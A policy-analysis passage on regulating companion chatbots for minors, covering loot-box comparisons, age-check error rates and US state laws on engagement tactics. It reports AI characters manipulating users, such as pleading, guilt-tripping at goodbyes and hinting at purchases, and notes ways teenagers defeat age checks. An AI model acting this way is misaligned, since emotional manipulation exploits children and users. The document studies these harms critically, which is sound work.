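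**Variable reward** carries over to character chatbots. Linky's random draws for cards are loot boxes, so a loot box rule can cover them on its existing reasoning if its definition extends beyond games. Genshin Impact shows how well random draws combine with affection for characters, since its most sought-after prizes are heroes whom players come to like.

The other form is the conversation itself. A user can't predict whether the next reply will be dull or enjoyable, so if the app charges for each message, the user is in a sense paying for a random reward. The EU proposal's term for loot boxes, "paid-for variable reward systems", could cover that if a court read it very broadly. But disclosing odds would make no sense, because nobody can list the possible replies or say which count as prizes. A cap on daily charges would be more useful.

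The problem of **heavy spenders** carries over only where spending has no ceiling. With a flat subscription, a child pays Character.AI no more than $9.99 a month for access, however attached the child becomes. Virtual currency and per-message charges have no such limit, so a few users could provide most of the revenue, as they do with loot boxes. Companion companies have not published how their revenue is distributed among users. Before deciding whether to cap monthly spending, a regulator could ask them what share comes from the top 5% of spenders, by age band.

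Cause and effect may be as hard to separate for companion chatbots as they are for loot boxes. A lonely teenager might use a character heavily because of loneliness, become lonelier because of the character, or both. Loot box rules show that a government can restrict a way of selling to such people before researchers have settled what causes what.

**Weak enforcement** is the most worrying problem that carries over. Xiao found loot boxes in 82 Belgian games using only a phone and some patience, and the authorities could have done the same. Regulators with too few staff to check a hundred shops will not do better with thousands of companion apps, many from small foreign companies. Petrov reports that the EU proposal would let the Commission investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. That may deter the big firms, but they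 are also the ones that complied in Belgium. For the rest, it is more practical to enforce rules through app stores, which can remove an app without finding its maker.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chatbots differ from loot boxes in price, prize, visibility and what the company sells. Most of the EU proposal's rules on games depend on a price or a prize. Here is how three of them would deal with some situations involving a minor, assuming that they applied to companion apps as well as games:

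| Situation | Ban on loot boxes | Prices in real money | Ban on paying to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app sells random draws for character cards | Covered | Covered | Depends on what the cards do |
| A dragon character's ride requires affection points, and a crystal that adds them costs 200 coins | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| A character pleads with a user who is about to cancel a $9.99 subscription | Not covered | The price is already clear | Not covered |
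| A character begs a free user not to go to bed | Not covered | Nothing is for sale | Not covered |

Loot box disclosure was meant to help buyers who don't know what an item will end up costing. Subscribers don't have that problem, because the monthly price is fixed. But a parent may not see how hard the app makes it to stop paying, so rules on cancellation fit better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that under the EU proposal, free trials could not become paid plans unless the customer actively accepted, and people could cancel online in a few clicks. A chatbot rule could add that once a user has chosen to cancel, no character may comment on the decision until the process is complete. A company could comply by keeping characters off the cancellation screens, but Replika shows them on its subscription screens.

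A legal definition built on chance would miss most chatbots, because they don't sell chance-based prizes. The crystal in the table, for example, has a fixed price and a guaranteed result. A ban on paying to progress comes closer to covering it, because the company has deliberately made the free route slow. The Epic settlement is also a better model here than the Genshin Impact one, because it concerned how Epic obtained a purchase, not what was inside it.

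**Private and variable conversations** make chatbots harder to inspect than loot boxes. Everyone who opens a game's shop sees roughly the same loot boxes, so Xiao could establish a violation by looking once. A character may plead with one user to stay and not with another. Suppose it pleads in 5% of goodbyes. An inspector who tested 20 goodbyes would have a 36% chance of seeing no pleading, and would need to test 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The company might also change the model the following week, which could make the results out of date.

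A rule that forbids manipulative replies would therefore be hard to enforce fairly. One such reply among millions would break it, while a company whose chatbot often manipulates users might pass a short inspection. A maximum rate, measured by a standard test, would suit chatbots better, much as a food regulator might allow a small amount of contamination. De Freitas and colleagues have shown that such a test is feasible, using 200 goodbyes per app.

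The deepest difference between loot boxes and companion chatbots is that attachment is the product being sold. A game company can sell the same swords at a fixed price instead of in loot boxes and keep most of its game, but a companion company that removed attachment would have little left to sell. Banning companies from creating attachment in minors would therefore come close to banning the product for them, and supporters of such a ban should defend it as one. A narrower rule would allow attachment but forbid companies from using it when a child is deciding whether to buy, cancel or leave.

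The EU's separate proposal for a KIDS Act takes the broader approach of requiring companies to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Loot box rules avoid this problem because an inspector can judge the design of a sale without examining its effect on any particular child.

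EU consumer law covers practices that distort a "transactional decision". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal makes clear this includes continuing to use a service, even without a purchase. This may be the most useful part of the Act for chatbots, although it does not mention games. The begging in the last row of the table could then be an unfair practice even though nothing was for sale.

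The same goes for the rule that lets adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use. According to Stanciuc, it covers features designed to have this effect and features whose effect the company could reasonably have foreseen. Regulators would not have to prove that anyone intended a character to encourage compulsive use. Petrov gives unprompted notifications and rewards for daily use as examples, and both are common in companion apps. It is less certain whether a character's pleading counts as a "feature". *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, so there are no earlier court rulings on its meaning.

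### Whether the comparison misleads

Defenders of chatbots can object that comparing them to loot boxes makes an ordinary product look like gambling. Someone who buys a loot box pays for a chance at an item they may not receive, whereas someone who pays for a companion chatbot gets the conversation the company advertised. Ambrose accepts that loot boxes and timed rewards exploit children, but he makes roughly this distinction and opposes bans on sycophancy. Ukie makes the related argument that blanket restrictions on games take decisions away from parents who know their own children.

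This objection is right about the evidence. Zendle and Cairns compared loot boxes with other purchases and found that the link with gambling problems was much weaker when chance wasn't involved. Nobody has shown anything equivalent for chatbots, such as that purchases encouraged by a character are associated with more regret or distress than the same purchases made from a plain menu. Until someone does, the loot box studies can't support a claim that character chatbots harm children. But clear prices and easy cancellation can be justified without those studies, since consumer law already requires both for products that nobody compares to gambling.

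Critics of companion apps worry that treating chatbots like loot boxes understates the problem. Loot box rules protect children's and parents' money, but most minors probably pay nothing for their chatbots. A 14-year-old who stays up until three because a character sounds hurt loses sleep, which those rules don't protect. A company could comply with every rule on currency, odds and cancellation and still sell advertisements beside that conversation.

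Sales rules are still worth having, though they are not enough on their own. Belgium's experience suggests that an ambitious ban does little if nobody checks compliance, and a child's attachment to a chatbot is far harder to check than what an app sells. Sales rules also affect engagement indirectly. If a company can't charge minors by the message or sell them relationship points, it has less to gain from keeping them in the conversation, though it could still earn money from advertising and hope they subscribe later.

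## How well age checks keep minors out or identify them

Rules that protect minors from loot boxes or pleading characters work only if a company can tell which of its users are minors. Even good age checks often mistake a 15-year-old for a 16-year-old, though they rarely mistake a 14-year-old for a 25-year-old. A company therefore has to choose between letting in some minors and inconveniencing more adults.

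### Five ways to establish an age

With **self-declaration**, users type in a birthdate. This costs almost nothing and reveals little about them, but it stops only children who tell the truth. For Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*, journalists opened Character.AI accounts with stated ages of 14, 16 and 17, which could no longer reach certain characters, and an adult account, which could reach all of them. A false birthdate would have defeated this filter. According to *The Age Gate Is Dead*, by the software-testing company QAwerk, the UK's data protection regulator fined Reddit £14.47 million in February 2026 for unlawful use of children's data and warned that self-declaration is easy to get around.

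A stated age can still show that a company knew it had young users. Georgetown Law's *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI and identified five practices that bear on what a platform knows about its users' ages, including stated ages and age-related data in network traffic.

**Document checks** compare a user with an official record of their birthdate. The Age Assurance Technology Trial, funded by the Australian government, calls this the most direct, high-assurance method. Document checks still fail if a child borrows a parent's passport, and they shut out people who have no documents. They also carry the highest privacy risk, because they can connect a person's legal name to an app where they may discuss their love life. According to PiunikaWeb, Character.AI uses an outside firm, Persona, which keeps identity documents for a week and doesn't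 give Character.AI direct access to them. Other firms may keep more. Some providers in the Australian trial were building tools to let regulators and police retrace people's age checks, according to preliminary findings reported by Biometric Update.

In **facial estimation**, the user takes a selfie and a model trained on faces of known ages estimates the user's age. The user doesn't have to give a name, and most providers in the Australian trial did not retain the image. Two providers could process it entirely on the user's device. But the estimate can be wrong by several years, and some users dislike showing their face.

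**Inference** estimates a user's age from information the company already has, such as how long the account has existed and when the user is online. Most users never notice it, which is convenient, but they may not know that the company is analysing their behaviour. Outsiders can't easily test its accuracy because they would need accounts with realistic histories and owners of known ages.

Finally, an **app store or device** could check a user's age once and pass the result to every app. PBS reports that Meta and other companies favour checks by app stores. Users wouldn't have to show documents to dozens of small companion apps, but a few large firms would have a record of everyone's age, and the checks wouldn't cover chatbots that people open in a browser. The error rate would depend on how the store established the user's age. Shared devices are also a problem. According to QAwerk, Meta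 admitted in 2025 that a check meant to stop teenagers from evading Instagram's restrictions had shut out parents who shared a device with them.

### Facial estimation near the age limits

Australia has published some of the best evidence on real teenagers. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports more than 27,000 facial tests, mostly on school students. For each age, the table shows the share of people the systems judged old enough.

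| True age | Passed a 13+ check | Passed a 16+ check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

Nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed as 16 or older. The systems must have tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, because an unbiased system would place most 15-year-olds below 16 even if its estimates were often wrong. The 16+ figures would have been worse if the trial had not excluded two providers for consistently poor performance. The systems wrongly refused 8.5% of 16-year-olds according to the trial's text, but 14% according to its table.

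The Australian Government concluded from the trial that age assurance is effective, "practical and achievable". That conclusion fits the table only if services don't expect software to enforce an exact age. The Age Check Certification Scheme calls that expectation a "fundamental misunderstanding" and recommends a buffer. For example, a service for adults might accept anyone who looks 21 or older, reject anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for more proof of age. But the trial found that some companies using these systems were unsure how to set the buffer, and that few providers gave them clear guidance.

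The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured what a buffer costs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, test algorithms on millions of official photographs. One measure imagines a service for adults that accepts anyone who looks older than a chosen threshold and challenges everyone else to provide more proof. These are the results for a strong algorithm from the French firm Idemia, from the August 2025 edition:

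| Apparent age needed to pass | Minors wrongly accepted | Adults challenged | Share of adults in the test younger than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.4% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | under 0.1% | 25.0% | 24.1% |

The last column is based on NIST's assumption that the service has equal numbers of adults of every age from 18 to 71. It almost matches the share of adults challenged, because even a very accurate system has to challenge nearly everyone younger than the threshold. Users of companion apps are probably much younger than NIST assumes. If half of an app's adult users were under 25, a system with a threshold of 25 would challenge roughly half of the adults, which is a serious problem for a company whose paying customers are mostly in their early twenties.

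Results also depend heavily on the algorithm. At a threshold of 25, the weakest algorithm in the test accepted 29% of minors. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 a newer algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest rate of wrongly accepted people in NIST's test at that threshold, 1.7%. The article doesn't specify which ages or photographs that figure covers, so it can't be compared directly with the table.

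Companies tend to report better accuracy than independent tests find. Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) reports an average error of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17, while providers in the Australian trial averaged between 2.4 and 3 years at those ages. Yoti also reports that its model estimates 99.3% of this age group to be under 21, so 0.7% would pass a check at that threshold. The latest Yoti algorithm in NIST's August 2025 results let through 4.8% of minors at the stricter threshold of 22. The photographs and mix of ages differed, which may explain part of the gap.

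Age checks misjudge some groups of teenagers more often than others. Among 17-year-olds born in East Africa, the same Yoti algorithm judged 11% of girls to be 25 or older, compared with about 1% of boys. The Guardian analysed the Australian trial's data and found lower accuracy for people from Indigenous and south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial's report had found no significant evidence that accuracy varied by skin tone.

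NIST's figures probably overstate how well these algorithms work in an app. The table is based on photographs from immigration offices with standard equipment, and the algorithms did worse on webcam pictures taken at border crossings. No one in the test tried to fool the system, as a 14-year-old strongly attached to a character might.

### Age checks in live use

#### Australia's minimum age

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

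The effect on children was much smaller than these numbers suggest. The regulator, eSafety, reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth between two surveys, from 52.4% in November and December 2025 to 42.1% in March and April 2026 (*Early days Early Insights*, 2026). Children often have several accounts or open new ones, so removing an account doesn't necessarily keep a child off a platform. Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban* reports that more than 80% still used social media and that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before. Some of that use may be legal, because the law restricts accounts, not viewing.

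Part of the problem was how platforms ran the checks. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms had encouraged children who had already given an age under 16 to try an age check. Some also let children repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. In the trial, a 13-year-old had a 38% chance of passing a 16+ check. If attempts were independent, three would give a 77% chance of passing at least once. Repeated selfies of one face are not really independent, but a child can change the lighting, the angle or their make-up between attempts.

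In March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, announced that it was moving to enforcement (*Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). To prove that a platform broke the law, eSafety must show that it failed to take reasonable steps, not just that some children still have accounts. None of these results concerns character chatbots, but unlimited retries would weaken a chatbot's age check in the same way.

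#### Roblox

In its response to the UK regulator Ofcom, Roblox said that since January 2026 everyone who wants to chat on the platform has had to complete a facial age check. One aim is to keep adults from contacting children they don't know. Errors in either direction can be dangerous, because a child mistaken for an adult loses protections and an adult mistaken for a child may be able to talk to children.

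Roblox says its age estimates for users under 18 are off by an average of 1.4 years, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. Individual errors can be much larger. One mother told Destructoid that the system had estimated her 10-year-old daughter's age as 16, and said she would not upload the girl's identification to correct it, even if she had any. MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism* describes a 23-year-old whom the system placed in the 16-to-17 group, a child who drew on wrinkles and a beard, and a player who passed as 21 or older with a picture of the musician Kurt Cobain. Some parents also completed the check for their children, which put the children in the adult category.

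These cases show how the check fails but not how often. A mother told the French child-protection group e-Enfance that Roblox had classed her son as an adult, which bypassed the parental controls, and that she had found no way to appeal. Roblox now offers several ways to correct an error. Users judged to be adults can redo the check once, and a parent with a linked account can correct a child's age once. These corrections help only if someone notices the mistake, and a child who gains access to adult features has little reason to report it.

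#### ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it would start predicting which ChatGPT accounts belonged to minors. The Decoder reports that the system uses signals such as times of use, the age of the account and the age the user gave. Users classed as minors get a version that restricts sexual role-play, graphic violence and some other content. Adults placed in this version can leave it by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI notes that a prediction can change over time, so the system may move an account to the teenage version after months of adult use. The same method could suit a character chatbot with regular users.

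ChatGPT's age-check system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder and by Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so it would miss about 12 million minors if that rate applied to all of them. The 12% figure comes from inside the company, and newer versions of the system may do better. The error rate mattered because OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content. Its wellbeing advisers reportedly opposed the plan unanimously, and the company then postponed the launch indefinitely.

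Neither article reports what share of adults the system mistook for minors. It certainly mistook some, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to providing more personal information to correct an error they had not made.

#### Character.AI and Replika

Character.AI introduced a new system for sorting users by age when it announced the end of open-ended chat for minors, Nolan reports. The system relies mainly on login information, platform activity and third-party signals, and users may have to show identification if it can't determine their age. On November 25, 2025, the deadline for removing minors, the verification feature was available only in the United States, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Some adults had already been classed as minors, and their only way to prove otherwise was to write to the company's support staff.

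No independent researcher appears to have tested this system's error rates. Georgetown Law's study predates it, and Futurism's accounts relied on stated ages. The *60 Minutes* login with a false age doesn't show how often the finished system misses minors. An outside researcher could recruit adults and, with parents' consent, teenagers who already have accounts, then compare their real ages with the company's classification. This would avoid exposing any child to a character they hadn't already chatted with.

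According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *AI*, Replika had no age check when Italy's data protection authority intervened in February 2023, even though its maker, Luka, claimed to exclude minors. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in May 2025 that the authority had fined Luka €5 million. Luka had added an age check by then, but the authority judged it still deficient in several respects.

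The fine also covered Luka's lack of a legal basis for using people's data and faults in its privacy policy, so the amount doesn't reflect the missing age check alone. It was large enough to matter, since Reuters' 2023 figures for paying users imply subscription income of roughly $17.5 million a year. But it came more than two years after the authority first intervened, and a company that gives little weight to penalties years away may still delay adding an age check.

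### Missed minors and flagged adults

An age check can miss minors or wrongly flag adults, two kinds of error that the technology blog Educated Guesswork explains using pregnancy tests. Suppose a companion app has one million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its check detects 88% of the minors, the rate implied by the report on OpenAI, and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, a figure chosen only for illustration. The check would then detect 88,000 minors and miss 12,000. It would also flag 45,000 adults, about a third of the 133,000 people flagged.

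That proportion depends on how many minors use the app. If only 2% of users were minors, the same check would flag 17,600 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be adults. The company could then truthfully complain that the check mostly inconvenienced adults, even though the check was no less accurate.

Most checks give each user a score, and the company chooses the score at which it flags someone. The next table shows the effect of moving that threshold, assuming that minors' and adults' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

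| Adults wrongly flagged | Number of adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults as a share of everyone flagged | Income lost per extra minor detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 31,100 | 12% | starting point |
| 5% | 45,000 | 12,000 | 34% | $1.30 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 6,200 | 49% | $5.40 |
| 20% | 180,000 | 2,400 | 65% | $16.60 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. As in the earlier example, it assumes that 5% of adults subscribe and each subscriber is worth $35, so the average adult is worth $1.75. It also assumes that 40% of wrongly flagged adults leave instead of proving their age. Going from the 5% row to the 10% row drives away 18,000 more adults, worth $31,500, and detects 5,800 more minors, at a cost of about $5.40 per additional minor.

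Each additional minor costs more to find than the last, because the company must search among users who seem increasingly like adults. A company that only wanted to maximize income would choose the loosest check available. One that expected each missed minor to cost it $10 in fines and settlements would accept the check in the 10% row but not the one in the 20% row.

Companies have an incentive to miss minors even if minors bring in no money. At Character.AI in 2026, the typical free user cost the company more than they brought in, so it had little financial reason to want children as users. But it risked losing adult subscribers if it asked too many of them for a selfie to check their age. The incentive is stronger if minors watch advertisements or spend virtual currency.

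A strict threshold drives away far fewer adults if those it flags can prove their age quickly and privately. If only 10% of them left instead of 40%, every figure in the last column would be a quarter as large. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* examines such multi-step systems, which can reduce error rates. But a second check for flagged users mainly corrects mistakes about adults, because the 12,000 minors who passed the first check never reach the second.

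The totals also combine missed minors of all ages. Software that bases its scores on faces probably misses mostly 16- and 17-year-olds, but a company that reports a single detection rate could be missing a worrying number of 13-year-olds without anyone noticing. A regulator would learn more from detection rates for each year of age, together with the share of adults flagged.

### Whether age checks can replace safer characters

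OpenAI presents age prediction partly as a way to "treat adults like adults". On this view, a company that can identify minors may give them a safer version and leave the adult version unchanged, since adults can decide for themselves whether they want a jealous or clingy companion. Tech Justice Law objected to Character.AI's removal of minors on almost the opposite grounds, saying that the features that foster dependence stayed in place for everyone else. Minors whom the check misses are also still exposed to those features.

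A rough calculation suggests that age checks and redesigned characters protect minors better together than either does alone. Suppose that all 100,000 minors in the example say goodbye to a character once a day, and that 26.5% of the replies are manipulative, as in the 2025 audit of Character.AI. With no protection, they receive 26,500 manipulative replies a day. An age check that moves 88% of the minors to a version without these replies cuts the number to about 3,200. Redesigning the characters so that only 2% of replies are manipulative, with no age check, cuts it to 2,000. Doing both cuts it to 240. The redesign also helps adults and doesn't require users to submit selfies.

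That is a reason to change the design first where adults would lose little. Few adults would cancel because a character stopped making them feel guilty for leaving at bedtime, and in the goodbye experiments guilt-laden replies made people less willing to keep using an app. Romantic role-play is different, because many adults pay for it. A company that wants to sell it to adults and keep it from minors needs some form of age check, even an imperfect one.

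Excluding minors can also send them to other apps. Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Restricted Access in 2026*, a blog post, tells people who repeatedly fail Character.AI's check that CrushOn AI has a similar library of characters and no face scan. The advice is for users the check has misjudged, but a 15-year-old can follow it just as easily. If 30% of the 88,000 minors detected in the example moved to an app with no checks, that would be 26,400 children, more than twice the number the check had missed. An Australian critic quoted by EducationHQ says the social media law likewise risks pushing children into "unregulated and dangerous online spaces".

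Nobody appears to have measured how many minors switch to less careful chatbots after losing access to one, so the 30% is only a guess. Some may do something else instead. eSafety's two-year study, which follows more than 4,000 children and families, could provide a first estimate for social media. The risk is probably smaller when a service moves minors to a restricted version, as ChatGPT does, because they still have something to use. But teenagers may also leave if they find the restricted version dull.

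Researchers at New York University's CSMaP, in *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, expect governments to combine parental controls, safeguards built in by developers and age checks on users. They are sceptical of these schemes, partly because people may say less to a chatbot, or stop using it, if they have to prove who they are. They see more promise in requiring companies to test their models and show how they reduce foreseeable harm, but warn that this approach is still vague and may be hard to enforce. One way to make it more specific would be to require companies to test how characters reply when users say goodbye, which they could do without knowing any user's age.

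## Laws that address engagement and selling by chatbots

Regulators can test how characters reply to a goodbye, but they can act on the results only if the law forbids some of those replies. Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and New York have passed laws that restrict how chatbots can reply when minors say goodbye, and all four take effect on January 1, 2027. California's older statute, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with disclosure and suicide prevention. The new laws cover several of the tactics that researchers found in companion apps, but most of these laws only require companies to take reasonable measures against a tactic. A company can adopt such measures without changing much about how its characters behave. The new laws contain almost nothing on advertising.

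### Telling users that a character is an AI

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the character is an AI even if the test isn't met. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a notice at the start of every conversation, whether or not a reasonable person would be misled, and for minors at least once an hour after that.

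Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI costs a company almost nothing under any revenue model, and an inspector can prove a breach with a screenshot. But compliance changes very little. Character.AI's spokesperson said every chat carried a disclaimer, yet in the 2025 audit 26.5% of its characters' replies to a goodbye were manipulative. A notice may help a six-year-old who is unsure what a toy is. A 14-year-old who has installed an app full of AI characters probably already knows they are AI, and can still feel guilty about leaving.

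Washington goes further by also requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a character from contradicting the notice. If a child asks a dragon character whether it is real and the character, staying in role, says yes, the reply arguably contradicts the notice.

### Breaks and time limits

California requires a reminder to take a break "at least every three hours" when a company knows the user is a minor. Oregon has the same interval, although the first draft of its law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546*, called for hourly reminders. Character.AI reported that active users spent about 120 minutes a day on the app, so a user who spent all that time in one sitting would not see a three-hour reminder. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that Connecticut, Washington and Georgia require hourly notices for minors, but in Connecticut and Washington these notices only repeat that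 the character is an AI.

California has since gone further. A law signed on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support, will limit how long minors can use chatbots, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). That month, the state also adopted a requirement for independent audits of how developers assess and reduce risks to children, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

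A time limit reduces income that rises with use, such as income from advertisements inside a chat and charges per message. It may help a company that sells flat subscriptions, because it lowers computing costs. In the earlier example, a subscriber who wrote less but renewed as often was worth $45 instead of $35.

The company's logs would show whether it enforced a limit, but the limit's effect depends largely on how the company defines a session. If the clock restarts when a child switches characters or closes the app for a minute, the child can chat all evening without reaching the limit. The character can also undermine a reminder. For example, it might beg for five more minutes when a child mentions the pop-up. Washington's law also requires measures against "statements designed to discourage taking breaks".

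### Rewards and pleas to stay

California's legislators first tried to regulate engagement directly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a version of Senate Bill 243 that required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The clause was still in the bill when it reached the Assembly, but it is not in the final law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243*, an analysis of the bill, lists the trade bodies TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among its opponents. Industry opposition may be why the clause was removed, though these groups opposed the bill as a whole.

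Oregon adopted a similar rule in *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a companion from giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behavior or maximise their time with it. When a user wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete an account, the company must also try to prevent "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy.

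Washington lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques", including expressions of distress at a goodbye, excessive praise, romantic bonds, prompts to come back for companionship, and encouragement to keep secrets from parents. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has nearly the same list. The two states differ in what a regulator has to prove, and the European Union's AI Act differs from both. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

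| Law | Deciding words | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Techniques "which cause" the chatbot to prolong an emotional relationship | Chat logs that show the technique and its effect, and weak safeguards |
| Connecticut | A technique "intended to extend interaction" | The same logs, plus evidence of intent |
| Oregon, on rewards | "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior" | The reward system, plus evidence of its purpose |
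| Oregon, on goodbyes | "simulated emotional distress" | Replies to a standard set of goodbyes, and weak safeguards |
| EU AI Act | "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour | A change in behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm |

Intent is hard to prove because training can make a character clingy without anyone choosing that. A company in Connecticut could truthfully testify that nobody wanted the dragon to plead, and the state could cite the training labels in response. If the reward model predicted whether users would write back, the company intended to extend conversations, though it may not have intended to do so by pleading. A court would have to decide whether intending to extend conversations is enough. The law might also discourage companies from publishing accounts as frank as Meta's, in which the company names engagement as the goal of training.

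The EU's wording avoids this problem because an effect is enough, but the harm must be serious, and one lost hour of sleep would probably not qualify.

Connecticut also forbids "optimizing user engagement" in a way that disregards the rest of its list. This adds little to the list, even though it resembles the rule that critics of engagement want, because a company that avoids the listed behaviour may optimise as much as it likes. New York's new law similarly restricts engagement optimisation that overrides a chatbot's "safety guardrails". That clause would not affect how a chatbot responds to goodbyes if the company had no guardrail on them.

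A company could show an inspector that it instructs its characters never to make a child feel guilty and that it filters out words such as "lonely". But if its reward model still gives higher scores to replies that users answer, training will tend to produce other replies that get answers just as well. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered the booking assistant's training data and it learned a new tactic.

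Listing forbidden tactics may even push companies towards tactics that work better. In the goodbye experiments, "one more thing" kept people writing for longer than a display of hurt did, and annoyed them less. Oregon's wording clearly covers displays of hurt but probably not "one more thing". Washington's list only gives examples, so a lawyer could argue that the law also covers "one more thing", but would have to show that it prolonged an emotional relationship and not just a chat.

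A company might also try to avoid Oregon's rule on rewards by moving its daily coins from the character's messages to the app's menu. The rule applies to rewards the companion delivers, so the company could argue that the coins no longer come from the companion.

A before-and-after test would be better evidence than a list of safeguards. If a company's rate of manipulative farewells fell from 26.5% to 2%, that would indicate its measures were reasonable, but a fall to 20% would suggest they were mostly for show. None of the state laws sets a maximum rate. China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft required companion services to stop when a user asked to leave and forbade them to obstruct the exit, which an inspector could test by saying goodbye to the chatbot. The draft also required a reminder after two hours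 of continuous use.

### Purchases and advertisements

Of the five state laws, only Washington's and Connecticut's directly address selling by characters. Washington requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop characters from asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary" to keep the relationship going. The requirement mainly affects companies that sell virtual currency. It could also cover a character that pleads with a user not to cancel, if a court treats a renewal as spending.

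The phrase "framed as necessary" is open to interpretation. A dragon that refuses to be friends unless the user buys a crystal breaks the rule. The dragon in the earlier example may not, because it only hints at the purchase, while the game's code makes it necessary. To prove a breach, an investigator would want to match chat logs to purchase records and see whether such hints cluster just before sales.

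Many game characters are exempt from these rules. California, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut all exempt a character in a game if it talks only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. A shopkeeper character that talks only about swords is therefore exempt no matter how hard it sells, but one that asks about a child's day may not be. All four states also exempt stand-alone voice devices, but California, Washington and Connecticut exclude devices that sustain a relationship. Oregon has no such condition, so the maker of an AI toy might claim the exemption there.

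Since October 1, 2026, a separate Connecticut rule has covered AI subscriptions for customers of any age. A company must disclose limits on use and whether it may reduce the quality of the service. Read literally, the rule also requires the customer to accept the terms in writing before each renewal. That would hurt companies that profit from subscribers who pay but rarely use the service. If monthly renewals fell from 80% to 70%, the value of the $45 subscriber would fall to $30. The company would then have more reason to make its characters attentive in the days before a renewal, which the rest of the law tries to prevent.

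Advertising brought in nearly half of Character.AI's revenue in August 2026, yet the chatbot provisions of the five laws don't restrict advertising. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is a possible model. It requires companies to label advertisements in a conversation and restricts the use of what people write to target those advertisements. Extending these rules to character chatbots would address hidden selling, but a company could still earn more from longer chats.

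China's draft rules required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. They also required tools that let the guardian block particular characters, limit usage time and prevent spending.

### Keeping minors out

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require companies to check users' ages and bar minors from AI companions. It is still a bill, and Congress is also considering several milder proposals. One is the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a framework for safety, privacy and parental control. The House approved a package on children's online safety in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee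 later advanced four rival measures, some of them on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

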